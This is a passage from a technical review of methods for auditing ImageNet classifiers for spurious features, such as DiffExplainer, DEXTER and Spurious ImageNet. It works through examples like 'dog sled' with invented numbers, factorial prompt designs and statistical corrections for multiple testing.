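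For "marmot", the pictures for two of the five features show rocks and those for the other three show marmots. Crowd workers had divided the features the same way.

The test relies on the search pushing the class probability up. If the search succeeds without drawing the object, something else must be enough for the classifier. But the rule checks only the object's pixels, not whether the classifier assigns the pictures to the class. When a search gets stuck and produces unclear pictures, as some of DiffExplainer's do, the object may be missing from these too, and the feature then counts as spurious even though the search failed. An auditor should first drop any picture that the classifier doesn't assign to the class.

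The threshold $\delta$ is a bigger problem. Pennisi and colleagues let the researcher choose it, but one value can't suit objects of very different shapes. The following example uses invented numbers, with $\delta$ set to 0.10.

| Class | Pictures with the object | Object's share of those pictures | Average over ten pictures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagpole | 10 of 10 | 2% | 0.02 | spurious |
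| Snorkel | 10 of 10 | 3% | 0.03 | spurious |
| Tiger | 3 of 10 | 50% | 0.15 | core |

A flagpole 12 pixels wide and 440 pixels high takes up only 2% of a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, so it falls below the threshold even though it is in every picture. The tiger is in only three of the ten pictures but passes. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would let the flagpole pass, but then a single false detection covering 15% of one picture would be enough to make a feature core.

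Counting pictures would work better than averaging pixels. The auditor could set a minimum size for each class's object and count the pictures, out of ten, in which the object reaches it. For a flagpole, the minimum might be half the share of the image that flagpoles take up in ordinary photographs.

In real data, size seems to distort the test. Moayeri and colleagues studied the 15 ImageNet classes for which crowd workers had judged all five top features spurious, among them "dog sled", "snorkel", "ski" and "patio". They had people outline the object in 19,097 training images and 750 validation images. These objects take up much less of the picture, and lie further from its centre, than those in a comparison set of more typical classes. Some are small, like a hockey puck, while others are long and thin, like a ski, or appear next to something much larger, like a snorkel.

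The same 15 classes make up the most spurious group in DiffExplainer's evaluation. A test that measured only the usual size of the object would therefore call many of their features spurious and agree with the crowd workers, without providing any evidence about the classifier. Size is still relevant because, according to *Corner Cases* (2025), background cues in ImageNet tend to be stronger where the object is small or off-centre. For example, a classifier is more likely to learn to use the sea if the snorkel is barely visible. A small object is therefore a fair reason to suspect the class, but the test is supposed to provide evidence about the feature.

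Finally, the test's list of expected concepts contains only the class name. DiffExplainer's picture for "ostrich" on the older network CaffeNet emphasises the legs. Legs are part of an ostrich, so the classifier is using legitimate evidence, but a detector searching for "ostrich" may not draw a box around them. Searching for the parts of the class object as well would help.

### DEXTER's verdicts

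DEXTER has no list of what a class should contain, so the language model that writes its report bases the verdict, "biased" or "not biased", on its own concept of the class. This works for any class without preparation, and a current language model can certainly identify a dog sled as a sled.

Carnemolla and colleagues used these verdicts to compare four ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, from 2012; the ordinary ResNet-50; the robust ResNet-50; and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. They found "lion" biased in none of the four, "baseball player" biased in all four, and "jeep" biased in the ordinary ResNet-50 but not in the robust one. For the robust ResNet-50, all three verdicts fit the crowd workers' labels, which were all core for "lion" and "jeep" and all spurious for "baseball player".

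If the verdicts are right, they can help in choosing a fix. A problem that the ordinary ResNet-50 has and the robust one lacks, like that of "jeep", might go away with a different training procedure. For a problem in all four classifiers, like that of "baseball player", Carnemolla and colleagues suggest collecting more data. But the verdict "biased" alone doesn't show what data to collect. For "baseball player", it could mean, among other things, that the pictures contain no player, that the players always stand on a baseball field, or that most of the players are of one sex. The robust network's report lists the cues "female athletes" and "softball context", which point to the players' sex and the type of game. Moayeri and colleagues instead suspect the uniform green grass and brown dirt of the field.

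In everyday English, "biased" suggests unfairness towards people. The captioner also has to describe the ethnicity and age of any person in a picture, so captions of baseball players give the report writer much more to base a finding of bias on than captions of lions do. The result for "jeep" probably has another cause, since a jeep isn't a person. One could test whether the presence of people affects the verdicts by comparing classes with people to classes without them, where the features have the same human labels.

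An unwritten standard can also change from one report to the next. The cues in the report on lions include "natural habitat" and "human interactions", and the class still passed. The cues for "howler monkey" are "natural habitat" and "lush, green environments", and crowd workers judged all five features spurious. The classifier may rely less on savannah than on forest, but if nobody has written down whether habitat is acceptable, a reader can't tell whether a verdict depends on the classifier or on how the language model treated habitat that time.

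One could easily give the report writer a list and ask it to place each picture in one of the four groups. This might show that two classifiers both described as "biased" differ a lot, with the object missing from 47 of 50 pictures for one and 12 of 50 for the other.

### From captions to a verdict for "dog sled"

Both papers report images for the dog-sled class that contain no sled. Pennisi and colleagues maximised the class output of CaffeNet and got dogs, snow and trees. Carnemolla and colleagues maximised the top five neural features for the class in the robust ResNet-50, and none of the resulting images showed a sled. The cues in their report on the class are "snowy landscapes", "human-animal interaction" and "specific dog breeds".

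The captions in the following example are invented, to show how one gets from 50 captions to a verdict. The auditor uses the list from above, with "dog sled", "dogsled" and "sled" as names, "runners" and "handlebar" as parts, and "snow" and "forest trail" as settings. Dogs aren't on it. They pull the sled but aren't part of it, and ImageNet has separate classes for huskies and malamutes. Typical captions might be:

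- Two grey huskies stand in deep snow in front of pine trees.
- A team of sled dogs in red harnesses runs along a snowy trail.
- A person in a thick parka kneels beside a malamute on a frozen lake.

A program turns the captions into a table and adds up the columns.

| Item | Captions that mention it (of 50, invented) |
|---|---|
| Dog, of any breed | 48 |
| Snow or ice | 46 |
| Trees | 31 |
| Harness | 17 |
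| The word "sled" | 14 |
| Person | 9 |
| Runners or handlebar | 0 |

The word "sled" appears in 14 captions, but 11 of them contain it only in "sled dogs", like the caption about the red harnesses. The other three describe an actual sled. A program that searches for words would count all 14, so it has to treat "sled dog" as a separate item.

All three pictures with a sled also show dogs, so the 50 pictures divide as follows.

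| | No dogs | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Sled | 0 | 3 |
| No sled | 2 | 45 |

Before reaching a verdict, the auditor should look at the 47 pictures whose descriptions don't mention a sled, which takes a minute or two. A captioner might leave out a small sled behind the dogs, although it's unlikely to do so 47 times. Asking GPT-4o mini whether each picture contains a sled is a worse check, because dogs in snow are likely to make it answer yes.

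If the pictures do lack sleds, the classifier labels pictures of dogs in snow "dog sled" even without a sled. Dogs, snow and trees could each be the cue. We can't separate the effect of dogs from that of snow using the captions, because nearly every picture with dogs also has snow. The two pictures without dogs suggest that snow or trees might sometimes be enough, but two pictures are very little evidence.

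The 47 out of 50 result shows that the classifier mislabels some photographs of huskies, and that the search found these mistakes more easily than it found pictures of sleds. It does not measure how often the classifier mislabels huskies, because the search was looking for pictures with high scores.

Adding dogs to the list wouldn't change this verdict. If the auditor counts a dog team as an acceptable setting, the 45 pictures move to the column without an unexpected cue, but the sled is still missing from 47 pictures. The choice would matter if all 50 pictures showed a sled with dogs. Then an auditor who had listed dogs would find no problem with the class, and one who hadn't would test whether the classifier also recognises a sled on its own.

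The other two procedures could each go wrong on these pictures. Grounding DINO, given the words "dog sled", might draw its boxes around the dogs, which fill much of each picture, and the feature would then count as core. DEXTER's report writer would get captions about sled dogs, harnesses and snowy trails under the heading "dog sled" and might conclude that they fit the class well.

A high score for the class name wouldn't show that the classifier relies on the right features either. The robust ResNet-50 assigned 98 of 100 pictures generated from the prompt "A picture of a dogsled" to the right class. Those pictures probably show dogs and snow too, so a classifier that ignores sleds could get the same score.

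### When context is legitimate evidence

The list of what the class should contain determines in advance which surroundings count against a classifier, and there is no agreed rule for choosing them. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined how 287 machine-learning papers explain what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if the relationship isn't causal, but only 12 of the papers used a causal definition. The others mostly relied on four practical standards, sometimes more than one at a time.

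For the class "patio", DEXTER's search passed through "house", "courtyard" and "terrace" before reaching its final word. WordNet lists "terrace" as a synonym of "patio", so a terrace is not a spurious feature. Whether a courtyard is one depends on the standard used to decide what the class should contain.

| A model should use only what... | Papers | Is a courtyard legitimate evidence for "patio"? |
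|---|---|---|
| holds on new data | 126 (44%) | Yes, if courtyards in the new pictures usually have patios too |
| is relevant to the task | 104 (36%) | Unclear, since a courtyard may contain a patio but isn't one |
| does no harm | 80 (28%) | Yes, since a mislabelled courtyard hurts hardly anyone |
| a person would use | 53 (18%) | Yes, since people also look at the walls and the house |

The best argument for accepting context is that some classes depend on it. A patio is a paved area next to a house, and the same paving in the middle of a town is a square. A baseball player without a field, a uniform or a bat is just a person. For such classes, no outline around "the object" would contain everything that makes the label correct. Pennisi and colleagues make a milder version of this argument, objecting that Salient ImageNet often dismisses context and texture as spurious, although these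 may be significant alongside the object's own features. They asked 100 graduate students in computer science what the generated pictures for each neural feature showed. For classes that crowd workers had found free of spurious features, the most common answer was the whole object, but others included texture and context. So context also appears where the classifier seems to be working properly.

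Bell and Wang add that ImageNet's labels make context look less relevant than it is. They discuss a photograph of an angler posing with a tench, a kind of fish. The photograph belongs to the class "tench", and ImageNet has no class for anglers, so everything except the fish counts as background. With a different list of labels, the angler might be the main subject.

One argument against accepting context is that it isn't part of the definition of the class, so a landbird over the sea is still a landbird. For this reason, Păduraru and colleagues want to stop a model from relying on a forest background, though they concede that it goes well with landbirds. Context that helps on most images also hurts accuracy on the rest, as with the fire hydrant in the warehouse.

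Classifiers also use context in place of the object. Moayeri and colleagues removed the object from the validation images of their 15 classes by painting it grey, painting a whole box around it grey, or covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture. With each method, a vision transformer still gave more than half of the images their original label. They also added equal amounts of noise to the object or to the background, and in many cases background noise reduced accuracy more. Pictures with grey boxes are unlike anything in the training data, so the exact numbers may not carry over to normal photographs, but the results still suggest that the model can use context without the object.

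For most classes, a workable compromise is to let context support the object but not replace it. Snow may raise the score of a picture with a sled in it, but snow and dogs without a sled should not be enough. Classes like "patio" need an extra step because the place is part of the word's meaning. The auditor can list "paved area" and "next to a house" as parts and require both, so that a paved courtyard beside a house counts as a patio but garden chairs on a lawn do not. Mistaking the chairs for a patio is a realistic error, since Moayeri and colleagues suspect that classifiers rely more on patio furniture than on the patio.

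The compromise still leaves open how well the classifier should do on an object in unusual surroundings. Bell and Wang criticise researchers for demanding that a model generalise without specifying to what, since no model can generalise to every possible collection of pictures. An auditor can avoid this by adding to the list the places where the classifier will be used. For example, a museum would need a classifier that recognises a dog sled on display, which someone sorting holiday photographs may never need.

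## Testing whether a reported cue changes the classifier's output

In the invented dog-sled example, dogs appear in 48 of the 50 captions and snow in 46, but these counts don't show that dogs or snow affect the classifier, since the generator may have added either. A description of a class's maximising images is therefore only a hypothesis about which cues matter. If a cue matters, pictures with it should get the class label more often than similar pictures without it. Testing this takes new pictures, because the hypothesis came from the old ones and will fit them whether or not it's true.

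To test a reported cue, researchers have generated pictures from the description, added the cue to a prompt that names the class, or collected photographs that show the cue without the object.

### Generating new pictures from the description

In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal test an ordinary ResNet-50. Google's text-to-image model Imagen generates the images, and DeepMind's vision-language model Flamingo captions them.

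1. *Measure a baseline.* Imagen draws many pictures from a prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The share that the classifier gets wrong is the baseline failure rate. Only serious errors count, where the classifier's top three labels include neither the true class nor a close relative of it in WordNet.
2. *Caption the failures.* Flamingo has to continue the baseline prompt, so the caption always contains the true class. One caption adds that the background is blurred and green, the fly is in focus, and it sits on a yellow flower.
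3. *Generate new pictures from each caption* and measure how often the classifier gets these wrong.
4. *Compare the two rates.* With $f(x)$ for the predicted label, $y$ for the true one and $z$ for the caption, the caption describes a real weakness if

$$P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid z\big) > P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid \text{class name only}\big).$$

5. *Shorten the caption.* Each sentence goes back into the baseline prompt by itself. The most promising one then loses its adjectives, which turns "it is on a yellow flower" into "it is on a flower".

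The same comparison works for descriptions of maximising images, where it needs no true label. An auditor who suspects that wooden boards trigger "padlock" can generate pictures of boards and count how many the classifier labels "padlock".

Wiles and colleagues report three cases in detail.

| True class | Sentence added | Serious errors, without → with | Specific wrong label | Share with that label, without → with |
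|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | "it is on a flower" | 0.48% → 4.11% | bee | 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish | "it is in a net" | 0.93% → 6.31% | chainlink fence | 0.00047% → 1.73% |
| Persian cat | "the background is green" | 0.11% → 0.64% | snow leopard | 0.00022% → 0.0032% |

The classifier mistakes a fly on a flower for a bee 497 times as often as a fly in general. This ratio makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the classifier still labels only about one in 140 flies on flowers "bee". These pictures contain the cue, a flower, without a bee, and the flower rarely outweighs the visible fly. Wiles and colleagues also tested two vision transformers, which chose "bee" for only about one in 4,400 and one in 37,000 pictures of flies on flowers.

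For each rate in the last column, they generated pictures until 20 had the wrong label, which took 1.4 million pictures of plain flies but only 2,800 of flies on flowers. Those counts put the ratio between the two rates at 500, but a count of 20 has a standard error of about 22%, so the true ratio could be from about 270 to 920. Measuring all six rates took more than 15 million pictures. An auditor needs far fewer, because a tiny baseline rate doesn't have to be measured precisely. If the classifier labels 20 of 2,800 pictures of flies on flowers as bees, and none of 2,800 pictures of plain flies, the flower clearly affects the label.

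The bigger worry is that the generated picture may be wrong and the classifier right. Imagen might sometimes draw a bee when asked for a fly on a flower. Wiles and colleagues generated ten pictures for each of 200 classes and found that 1.45% showed something from the wrong WordNet family. That is three times the baseline failure rate for flies, so someone has to look at the pictures counted as failures when there are so few.

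The researchers repeated the test with other sources of pictures. With 30 pictures per prompt from the generator DALL·E 2, adding the flower raised the number of "bee" predictions from zero to nine. That is 30% of the pictures, compared with less than 1% for Imagen, so the effect was in the same direction but much larger. With 30 photographs per search from Google Image Search, "bee" predictions rose from zero to two when the query changed from "fly" to "fly on flower", and "chainlink fence" predictions rose from zero to four when it changed from "crayfish" to "crayfish in net". The Google counts are too small to mean much. If the flower made no difference, a gap of at least two would still occur about half the time, and if the net made no difference, a gap of at least four would occur about 11% of the time.

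A larger check used up to 100 web photographs per prompt and five ResNet-50s to test 36 more pairs of a true class and a wrong label. In six of them, the added sentence raised the error rate. Flying robins, for example, got the label "hummingbird" 10.31% of the time, compared with 1.10% for robins in general. In the other 30, the wrong label never appeared. Wiles and colleagues presume there were too few photographs to reveal the error. This is plausible for rare errors, since an error that occurs 1% of the time would be missed in 100 photographs about 37% of the time. But a small sample can't explain the feather boa result. When the prompt added that the boa was white and fluffy, the classifier labelled 41.67% of Imagen's pictures "Maltese dog", but none of the web photographs. Either the search returned different boas or Imagen draws unusually dog-like ones, and in both cases the error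 rate on generated images is weak evidence of the rate on photographs.

The procedure can also report a weak cue because the generator rarely produces images containing a stronger one. For Persian cats, it reported a green background. When the researchers wrote their own prompt with the cat walking in snow, the classifier predicted "snow leopard" five times as often as with the green background. Serious errors rose from 0.64% to 8.15%. Imagen rarely generates a Persian cat in snow unless the prompt mentions it, so none of the captions of failures had included snow.

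### Adding the cue to a prompt that names the class

Carnemolla and colleagues used a shorter test to check whether DEXTER's reports describe the classifier or details the language model made up. For each of their 30 classes, GPT-4o mini extracted visual cues from the report. Stable Diffusion generated 100 images from the prompt "A picture of a [class name]" and 100 more from a prompt that added the cues. A cue counted as grounded if the images made with the cues had the higher activation score on the robust ResNet-50.

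The mean score rose from 64.73 to 81.06, a gain of 16.33 points with a 95% interval from 7.43 to 25.24. The score rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. The paper concludes that the reports are strongly grounded, because the cue raised the score or left it unchanged in 27 of 30 classes.

That count includes the seven unchanged classes as successes, but they could not have improved. They are among the nine classes that already scored 100 with the plain name. Without those nine, the result looks better, since 20 of the remaining 21 classes improved and the average gain over all 21 was about 24 points. The improvement is real, but its cause is less clear, as some of the prompts show.

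| Class | Phrases added to the class name | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miniskirt | women wearing miniskirts | 19 | 100 |
| Hockey puck | ice hockey gameplay; player confrontations | 0 | 79 |
| Snorkel | young individuals; sharks | 41 | 94 |
| Space bar | grid layouts with framed artworks; black-and-white imagery | 6 | 57 |
| Library | books; organised indoor area; spacious room with furniture and people | 76 | 97 |
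| Seat belt | human subjects | 56 | 73 |
| Rifle | individuals in dark clothing; jackets; sunglasses; aiming | 85 | 68 |

The largest gain comes from "women wearing miniskirts", a cue that repeats the class name. It may help because the classifier relies on seeing a woman, or just because it produces a clearer picture of a miniskirt. Other cues also nearly restate the class, such as "various types of boots" for a cowboy boot, "musical instrument" for a cello and "armored vehicle" for a tank.

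In the puck example, adding the words "ice hockey gameplay" may have led the generator to draw the right kind of puck. That would raise the score even for a classifier that looked only at the puck. One could distinguish the two explanations by generating pictures of ice hockey without a puck.

The paper describes the test as checking the single most salient cue, but GPT-4o mini's instructions allowed up to five phrases, and most prompts add at least two. So the snorkel result doesn't show whether the young people or the sharks made the difference. For a class with five cues, testing each phrase alone and then the full prompt with each phrase left out would take 12 prompts, including the plain name and the full prompt. Wiles and colleagues do the first of these steps when they try a caption one sentence at a time.

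It's also possible that any extra detail raises the score. ChatGPT's detailed prompts are evidence against this, since they scored below the plain class names on the same 30 classes. A more direct control would add the same number of cues, in the same style, from another class's report.

The clear failure is "rifle", which fell by 17 points. The other two, "bubble" and "tank", fell by five points and one point. Carnemolla and colleagues take the fall for "rifle" as evidence of hallucination, but there is another possible explanation. "Sunglasses" is also an ImageNet class, so a picture of a gunman in sunglasses can be labelled "sunglasses" even if dark clothing does raise the score for "rifle". Listing the labels that replaced "rifle" would show whether this happened. Recording the class probability as well as the label would also make it possible to measure the effect of cues in the nine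 classes that started at 100.

The average gain applies only to this set, which has a much larger share of heavily spurious classes than ImageNet as a whole. An audit of all 1,000 classes should have more cases where the plain name already scores 100 and the test shows nothing.

### Photographs of the cue without the object

Both tests so far keep an object in the prompt and depend mostly on generated pictures. A harmful spurious feature should also change the classifier's output on real photographs with no class object in them. Neuhaus and colleagues published the photographs they used to compute their separation scores as a test set called Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes.

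They took one component for each class from those their labellers had marked as spurious. They then searched about 9 million photographs from OpenImages, a public collection. For each class, they kept the photographs that at least two of four classifiers assigned to it and sorted these by how strongly they activated the component. Two people went through the photographs from the top and recorded whether each contained the class object, only the spurious feature, or neither. A photograph entered the test set only if both people found the spurious feature in it without the class object.

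The collection limits what the test set can contain. OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders, so many of the photographs found there for "hummingbird" show red flowers instead. In such cases, the researchers also searched the photo site Flickr for phrases such as "hummingbird feeder".

The separation score for class $k$ is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). With $p_k$ for the classifier's probability for the class, it is the chance that a random ImageNet test image of the class gets a higher probability than a random photograph of the cue:

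$$\text{AUC}_k = P\big(p_k(x_{\text{object}}) > p_k(x_{\text{cue}})\big).$$

The reported figure is the average over the 100 classes. A classifier that ignored the cues should score very close to 1, since none of the photographs contains the object. The table shows some of the results.

| Classifier | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
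| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| VOLO-D5 (512-pixel images) | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k only | not reported | 0.931 |

VOLO-D5 has the best result of any model trained on ImageNet alone, but its AUC is still well below 1. The deeper ResNet-101 is slightly more accurate than the ResNet-50 but relies on the cues much more. Training first on ImageNet-21k helps, probably because it has separate classes for some of the cues, such as flags and bird feeders, so the model has to learn to tell a flag from a flagpole. Training on ordinary ImageNet afterwards removes some of the benefit, and the AUC can still be as low as 0.5 for "flagpole" and a few other classes.

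A classifier can have a high AUC and still mislabel many cue photographs, because AUC only compares probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives every real hummingbird a "hummingbird" probability of 0.99 and every feeder 0.60. Its AUC is a perfect 1, yet it labels every feeder "hummingbird". Something similar happens with "quill", where the cue is handwriting. A ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k has an AUC of 0.93 for this class but labels most of the handwriting photographs "quill" (71% according to the paper's text, 76% according to a figure caption). An auditor should report both the AUC and the share of cue photographs that get the class label.

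Neuhaus and colleagues chose photographs that at least two classifiers had already misclassified, so the share measures how far the error spreads to other classifiers, not how common it is. The thirty photographs in their SpuFix test, which they gathered without using any model, come closer to measuring how common it is.

The error spreads much further in some cases than in others. MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, ran four classifiers on the photographs for six of the classes. The table gives the percentage of each class's photographs that each classifier assigned to that class.

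| Class | ResNet-50, older weights | ResNet-50, newer weights | Robust ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | 60 | 37 | 93 | 33 |
| Freight car | 73 | 89 | 99 | 83 |
| Fireboat | 67 | 68 | 64 | 45 |
| Gondola | 49 | 73 | 99 | 51 |
| Flagpole | 95 | 97 | 100 | 97 |
| Koala | 48 | 51 | 48 | 39 |

Flags trigger "flagpole" in nearly every case, so that cue probably comes from the training images. The feeders and flowers trigger "hummingbird" in 93% of cases for the robust network but only 33% for the vision transformer. A cue found by inspecting a robust stand-in may therefore be much weaker in the classifier people use, so an auditor has to test it there too.

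MaungMaung and colleagues then tried to make pictures that fool all four classifiers. For each class, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on six photographs that all four had mislabelled. The new pictures fooled the classifiers more often in nearly every case, and the vision transformer labelled 98% of the pictures made for the "hummingbird" class as hummingbirds. The pictures are useful for stress-testing, but the rates don't measure how common the error is, because the researchers trained the generator on photographs that fool these classifiers.

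A small experiment in the same paper shows how narrow a cue can be. A red flower and a red bird feeder both got the label "hummingbird", but the same flower in another colour did not, nor did a backpack in the style of the red flower. When the prompt placed the flower on a beach or in a market, the pictures that clearly showed the new setting no longer fooled every classifier. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that an auditor should vary a cue's colour and surroundings before accepting or rejecting it, because testing "flower" only with white flowers, for example, might wrongly clear the classifier.

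### Crossing the object with the cue

DEXTER's test never shows the cue without naming the object, and Spurious ImageNet has no photographs of the object without the cue, so each test lacks a case needed to interpret its result. A better design generates images for all four combinations of object and cue, each present or absent, and keeps everything else the same. For "dog sled", with dogs as the cue, this takes four prompts. The numbers below are invented, for 200 images per prompt.

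| | No dogs | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| No sled | "an empty snowy trail": 4 (2%) | "huskies on a snowy trail": 140 (70%) |
| Sled | "an empty sled on a snowy trail": 30 (15%) | "huskies pulling a sled on a snowy trail": 194 (97%) |

The four rates are $r_{\text{neither}}$, $r_{\text{cue}}$, $r_{\text{object}}$ and $r_{\text{both}}$. Adding the cue raises the rate by $r_{\text{cue}} - r_{\text{neither}}$, or 68 points, when the object is absent, and by $r_{\text{both}} - r_{\text{object}}$, or 82 points, when it is present. Adding the sled without the dogs raises it by only 13 points. This classifier has mostly learned to detect dogs, and the cue is a harmful spurious feature because images with dogs but no sled get the label 70% of the time.

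If huskies without a sled had scored 3% and an empty sled 60%, the classifier would satisfy the rule that context may support the object but not replace it. Dogs would still raise the score when there is a sled, but they couldn't produce a high score without one.

DEXTER's test on the same class found almost no effect, because the plain prompt already scored 98 and the prompt with snow, dogs and people scored 100. Both sets of pictures probably contained dogs, so the test could not show their effect.

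Unlike captions, the design can also separate cues that always appear together. Adding snow as a third factor gives eight prompts, including huskies on a summer lawn and an empty sled on a summer lawn. At 200 pictures per prompt, one class needs 1,600 pictures.

Several details decide whether the result means anything.

- Prompts should describe what is in the picture. Asking for "huskies without a sled" may well produce a sled.
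- Someone has to check that each picture belongs in its cell, and replace those that don't, without knowing which label the classifier gave. Otherwise it's tempting to find a faint sled in the pictures that the classifier called "dog sled". At two seconds each, 800 pictures take less than half an hour. A vision-language model is a poor substitute here, because dogs in snow can mislead it too.
- A placebo cue, such as ravens, goes through the same four prompts. If ravens raise the rate as much as dogs do, the gain comes from adding detail and not from the dogs.
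- Each prompt needs several wordings. A thousand pictures from one sentence measure the effect of that sentence very precisely, but another sentence with the same meaning may have a different effect.

The test should then use real photographs in the same four cells, even if there are only 50 in each. If dogs without a sled trigger the class in generated pictures but not in photographs, the generator is probably adding something that triggers it, as may have happened with the feather boa. Photographs of an empty sled will be harder to find, and a museum's collection may be a better place to look than the web. Another option is to edit the cue in a photograph, which keeps almost everything else the same. DiG-IN did this by removing the sand around a fiddler crab.

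### Deciding whether a difference is real

DEXTER's rule counts a cue as grounded if the score rises by even one picture. For "baseball player" the score rose from 98 to 100, which could easily be chance. Even if cues had no effect, almost half would pass when scores weren't close to 0 or 100.

The seat-belt class makes a good worked example. The classifier assigned 56 of 100 pictures to the class with the plain prompt and 73 of 100 with "human subjects" added. If the cue has no effect, both counts come from the same underlying rate, and the best estimate of this rate is $(56+73)/200 = 0.645$. The standard error of the difference between two such samples is

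$$\sqrt{0.645 \times 0.355 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{100}\right)} \approx 0.068,$$

and the observed difference, 0.17, is $z = 0.17/0.068 \approx 2.5$ standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in either direction about 1.2% of the time. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 4 to 30 points, so the cue probably has some effect, but it could be small or large. For "rifle", the same calculation gives a $z$ of about −2.8, so the fall is probably real too.

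These figures are convincing if the auditor chose the cue in advance, but not if the cue came out of a full audit. Suppose an audit tests five cues for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and none of the 5,000 has any effect. At the usual threshold, $z > 1.96$, about 2.5% of the cues, or 125, would still seem to raise the score, and the seat-belt cue would look just like these false findings.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 5,000 tests, the threshold for each becomes $0.05/5{,}000 = 0.00001$, which requires a $z$ of about 4.4, so the seat-belt result fails. To pass at the same two rates, it would need about 310 pictures per prompt, because $z$ grows with the square root of the number of pictures. Even then it would pass only about half the time, since the measured gap will often fall below the true one. With about 440 pictures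 per prompt, it would pass 80% of the time.

Bonferroni's correction guards against even one false finding, which is stricter than most audits need. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted. It sorts the 5,000 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{5{,}000}\times 0.05,$$

then accepts every cue up to that rank. The seat-belt cue, with a p-value of 0.012, would pass if at least 1,200 cues had p-values that small. So whether to believe this cue depends on how many of the others hold up. If a quarter of the reported cues really do move the classifier, a $z$ of 2.5 is decent evidence, but if almost none do, it's probably a false alarm.

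Generating more pictures is feasible. At DEXTER's speed of about 15 seconds per 100 pictures, testing the plain prompt and five cues on 440 pictures each would take four to five days for all 1,000 classes. It's faster to screen with 100 pictures per prompt, which takes about a day, and then retest the cues that pass on 400 new pictures per prompt. Only about three of 125 false alarms would pass the retest, while a true gap of 17 points would nearly always pass.

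The retest needs new pictures for both prompts. Cues that pass the screening tend to have scored well partly by chance, so their first scores overstate the effect. The same applies to the best sentence in a caption or the best of five phrases. In each case, the reported score should come from the second set of pictures.

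## Trials on classifiers with known biases

Nobody has a full list of ImageNet's spurious features, so auditors of an ImageNet classifier can test the cues they report but can't count the ones they missed. Researchers therefore test methods on classifiers with a known bias. They skew the training data, or assemble a classifier from parts, so that one attribute matters, and then check whether a method names it.

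Trials on a classifier with a known bias also need a classifier without that bias. A method that reports gender bias in every face classifier will report it in the one where it was planted, but this doesn't show that the method can tell biased classifiers from unbiased ones.

### Six age ranges, six ethnicities

Pennisi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to estimate age using FairFace, a collection of more than 100,000 face photographs balanced across seven demographic groups. They chose photographs from it so that each age range was paired with one ethnicity.

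| Age range | Ethnicity |
|---|---|
| 10–19 | Black |
| 20–29 | East Asian |
| 30–39 | Latino-Hispanic |
| 40–49 | Middle Eastern |
| 50–59 | Southeast Asian |
| 60–69 | White |

They then ran DiffExplainer on the classifier. According to the paper, the generated faces distinctly show the planted ethnicity and fine details related to age. The evidence is a set of printed pictures that nobody scored.

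Comparing the six age ranges helps separate the classifier's bias from the diffusion model's. A diffusion model tends to draw certain kinds of face whatever the classifier does, but if that were the whole explanation, the faces for all six age ranges would look alike. It would also have been easy to score the result by removing the labels and asking people who don't know the pairing to match the six sets of pictures to the six ethnicities. Someone guessing would get all six right once in 720 tries on average. Some mistakes would be the judges' own, since it can be hard to tell a Latino-Hispanic face from a Middle Eastern one.

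DiffExplainer's automatic test would probably have missed this bias, because it checks whether the class object is in the picture, and every picture here shows a face. A person has to look at several classes side by side to notice that ethnicity changes with age. This pairing is also about as strong as a bias can be, so the trial gives little evidence about whether the method would reveal a milder one.

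### Four reports on two age classifiers

DEXTER's trial on faces used the two age classifiers that Carnemolla and colleagues trained, one on data with the sexes skewed by age group and the other, as a control, on balanced data. The table compares DEXTER's four reports with what the researchers planted.

| Classifier and class | Planted | Possible biases in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed, 20–29 | Too many men | Skin tones; idealised facial features; a "slight focus" on men |
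| Skewed, 50–59 | Too many women | Faces too young; lighter skin and mostly women; neutral or serious expressions |
| Balanced, 20–29 | Nothing | None |
| Balanced, 50–59 | Nothing | Too many serious or neutral faces, though the class is "not inherently biased" |

All four reports are right about gender, even though the method used no training photographs. Both reports on the skewed classifier name the correct sex, and neither report on the balanced one claims a gender bias.

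The two reports on the skewed classifier contain seven claims of bias in total, and only two concern gender, the planted bias. Someone who didn't know which bias had been planted would probably start with the first claim listed for the younger class and collect more photographs of young people with other skin tones, which would leave the gender bias in place.

DEXTER used the same image generator and captioning instructions for both classifiers, but its report on the balanced classifier's younger class cites a variety of skin tones as a reason to call the class unbiased. So the generator and instructions don't produce a complaint about skin tone every time. With only one published report per class, though, the difference could be chance. Repeating the whole procedure ten times for each classifier would help to settle this. If the complaint appeared in seven reports on the skewed classifier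 and six on the balanced one, an auditor could ignore it.

### What the ratings measure

Carnemolla's group scored the reports in three ways: ratings from people, ratings from GPT-4, and similarity to a report made from the training photographs.

| Classifier and class | People (1–5) | GPT-4 (1–5) | Similarity to training-image report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed, 20–29 | 4.20 | 4.29 | 0.92 |
| Skewed, 50–59 | 4.10 | 4.63 | 0.91 |
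| Balanced, 20–29 | 3.89 | 4.80 | 0.85 |
| Balanced, 50–59 | 3.88 | 4.19 | 0.91 |

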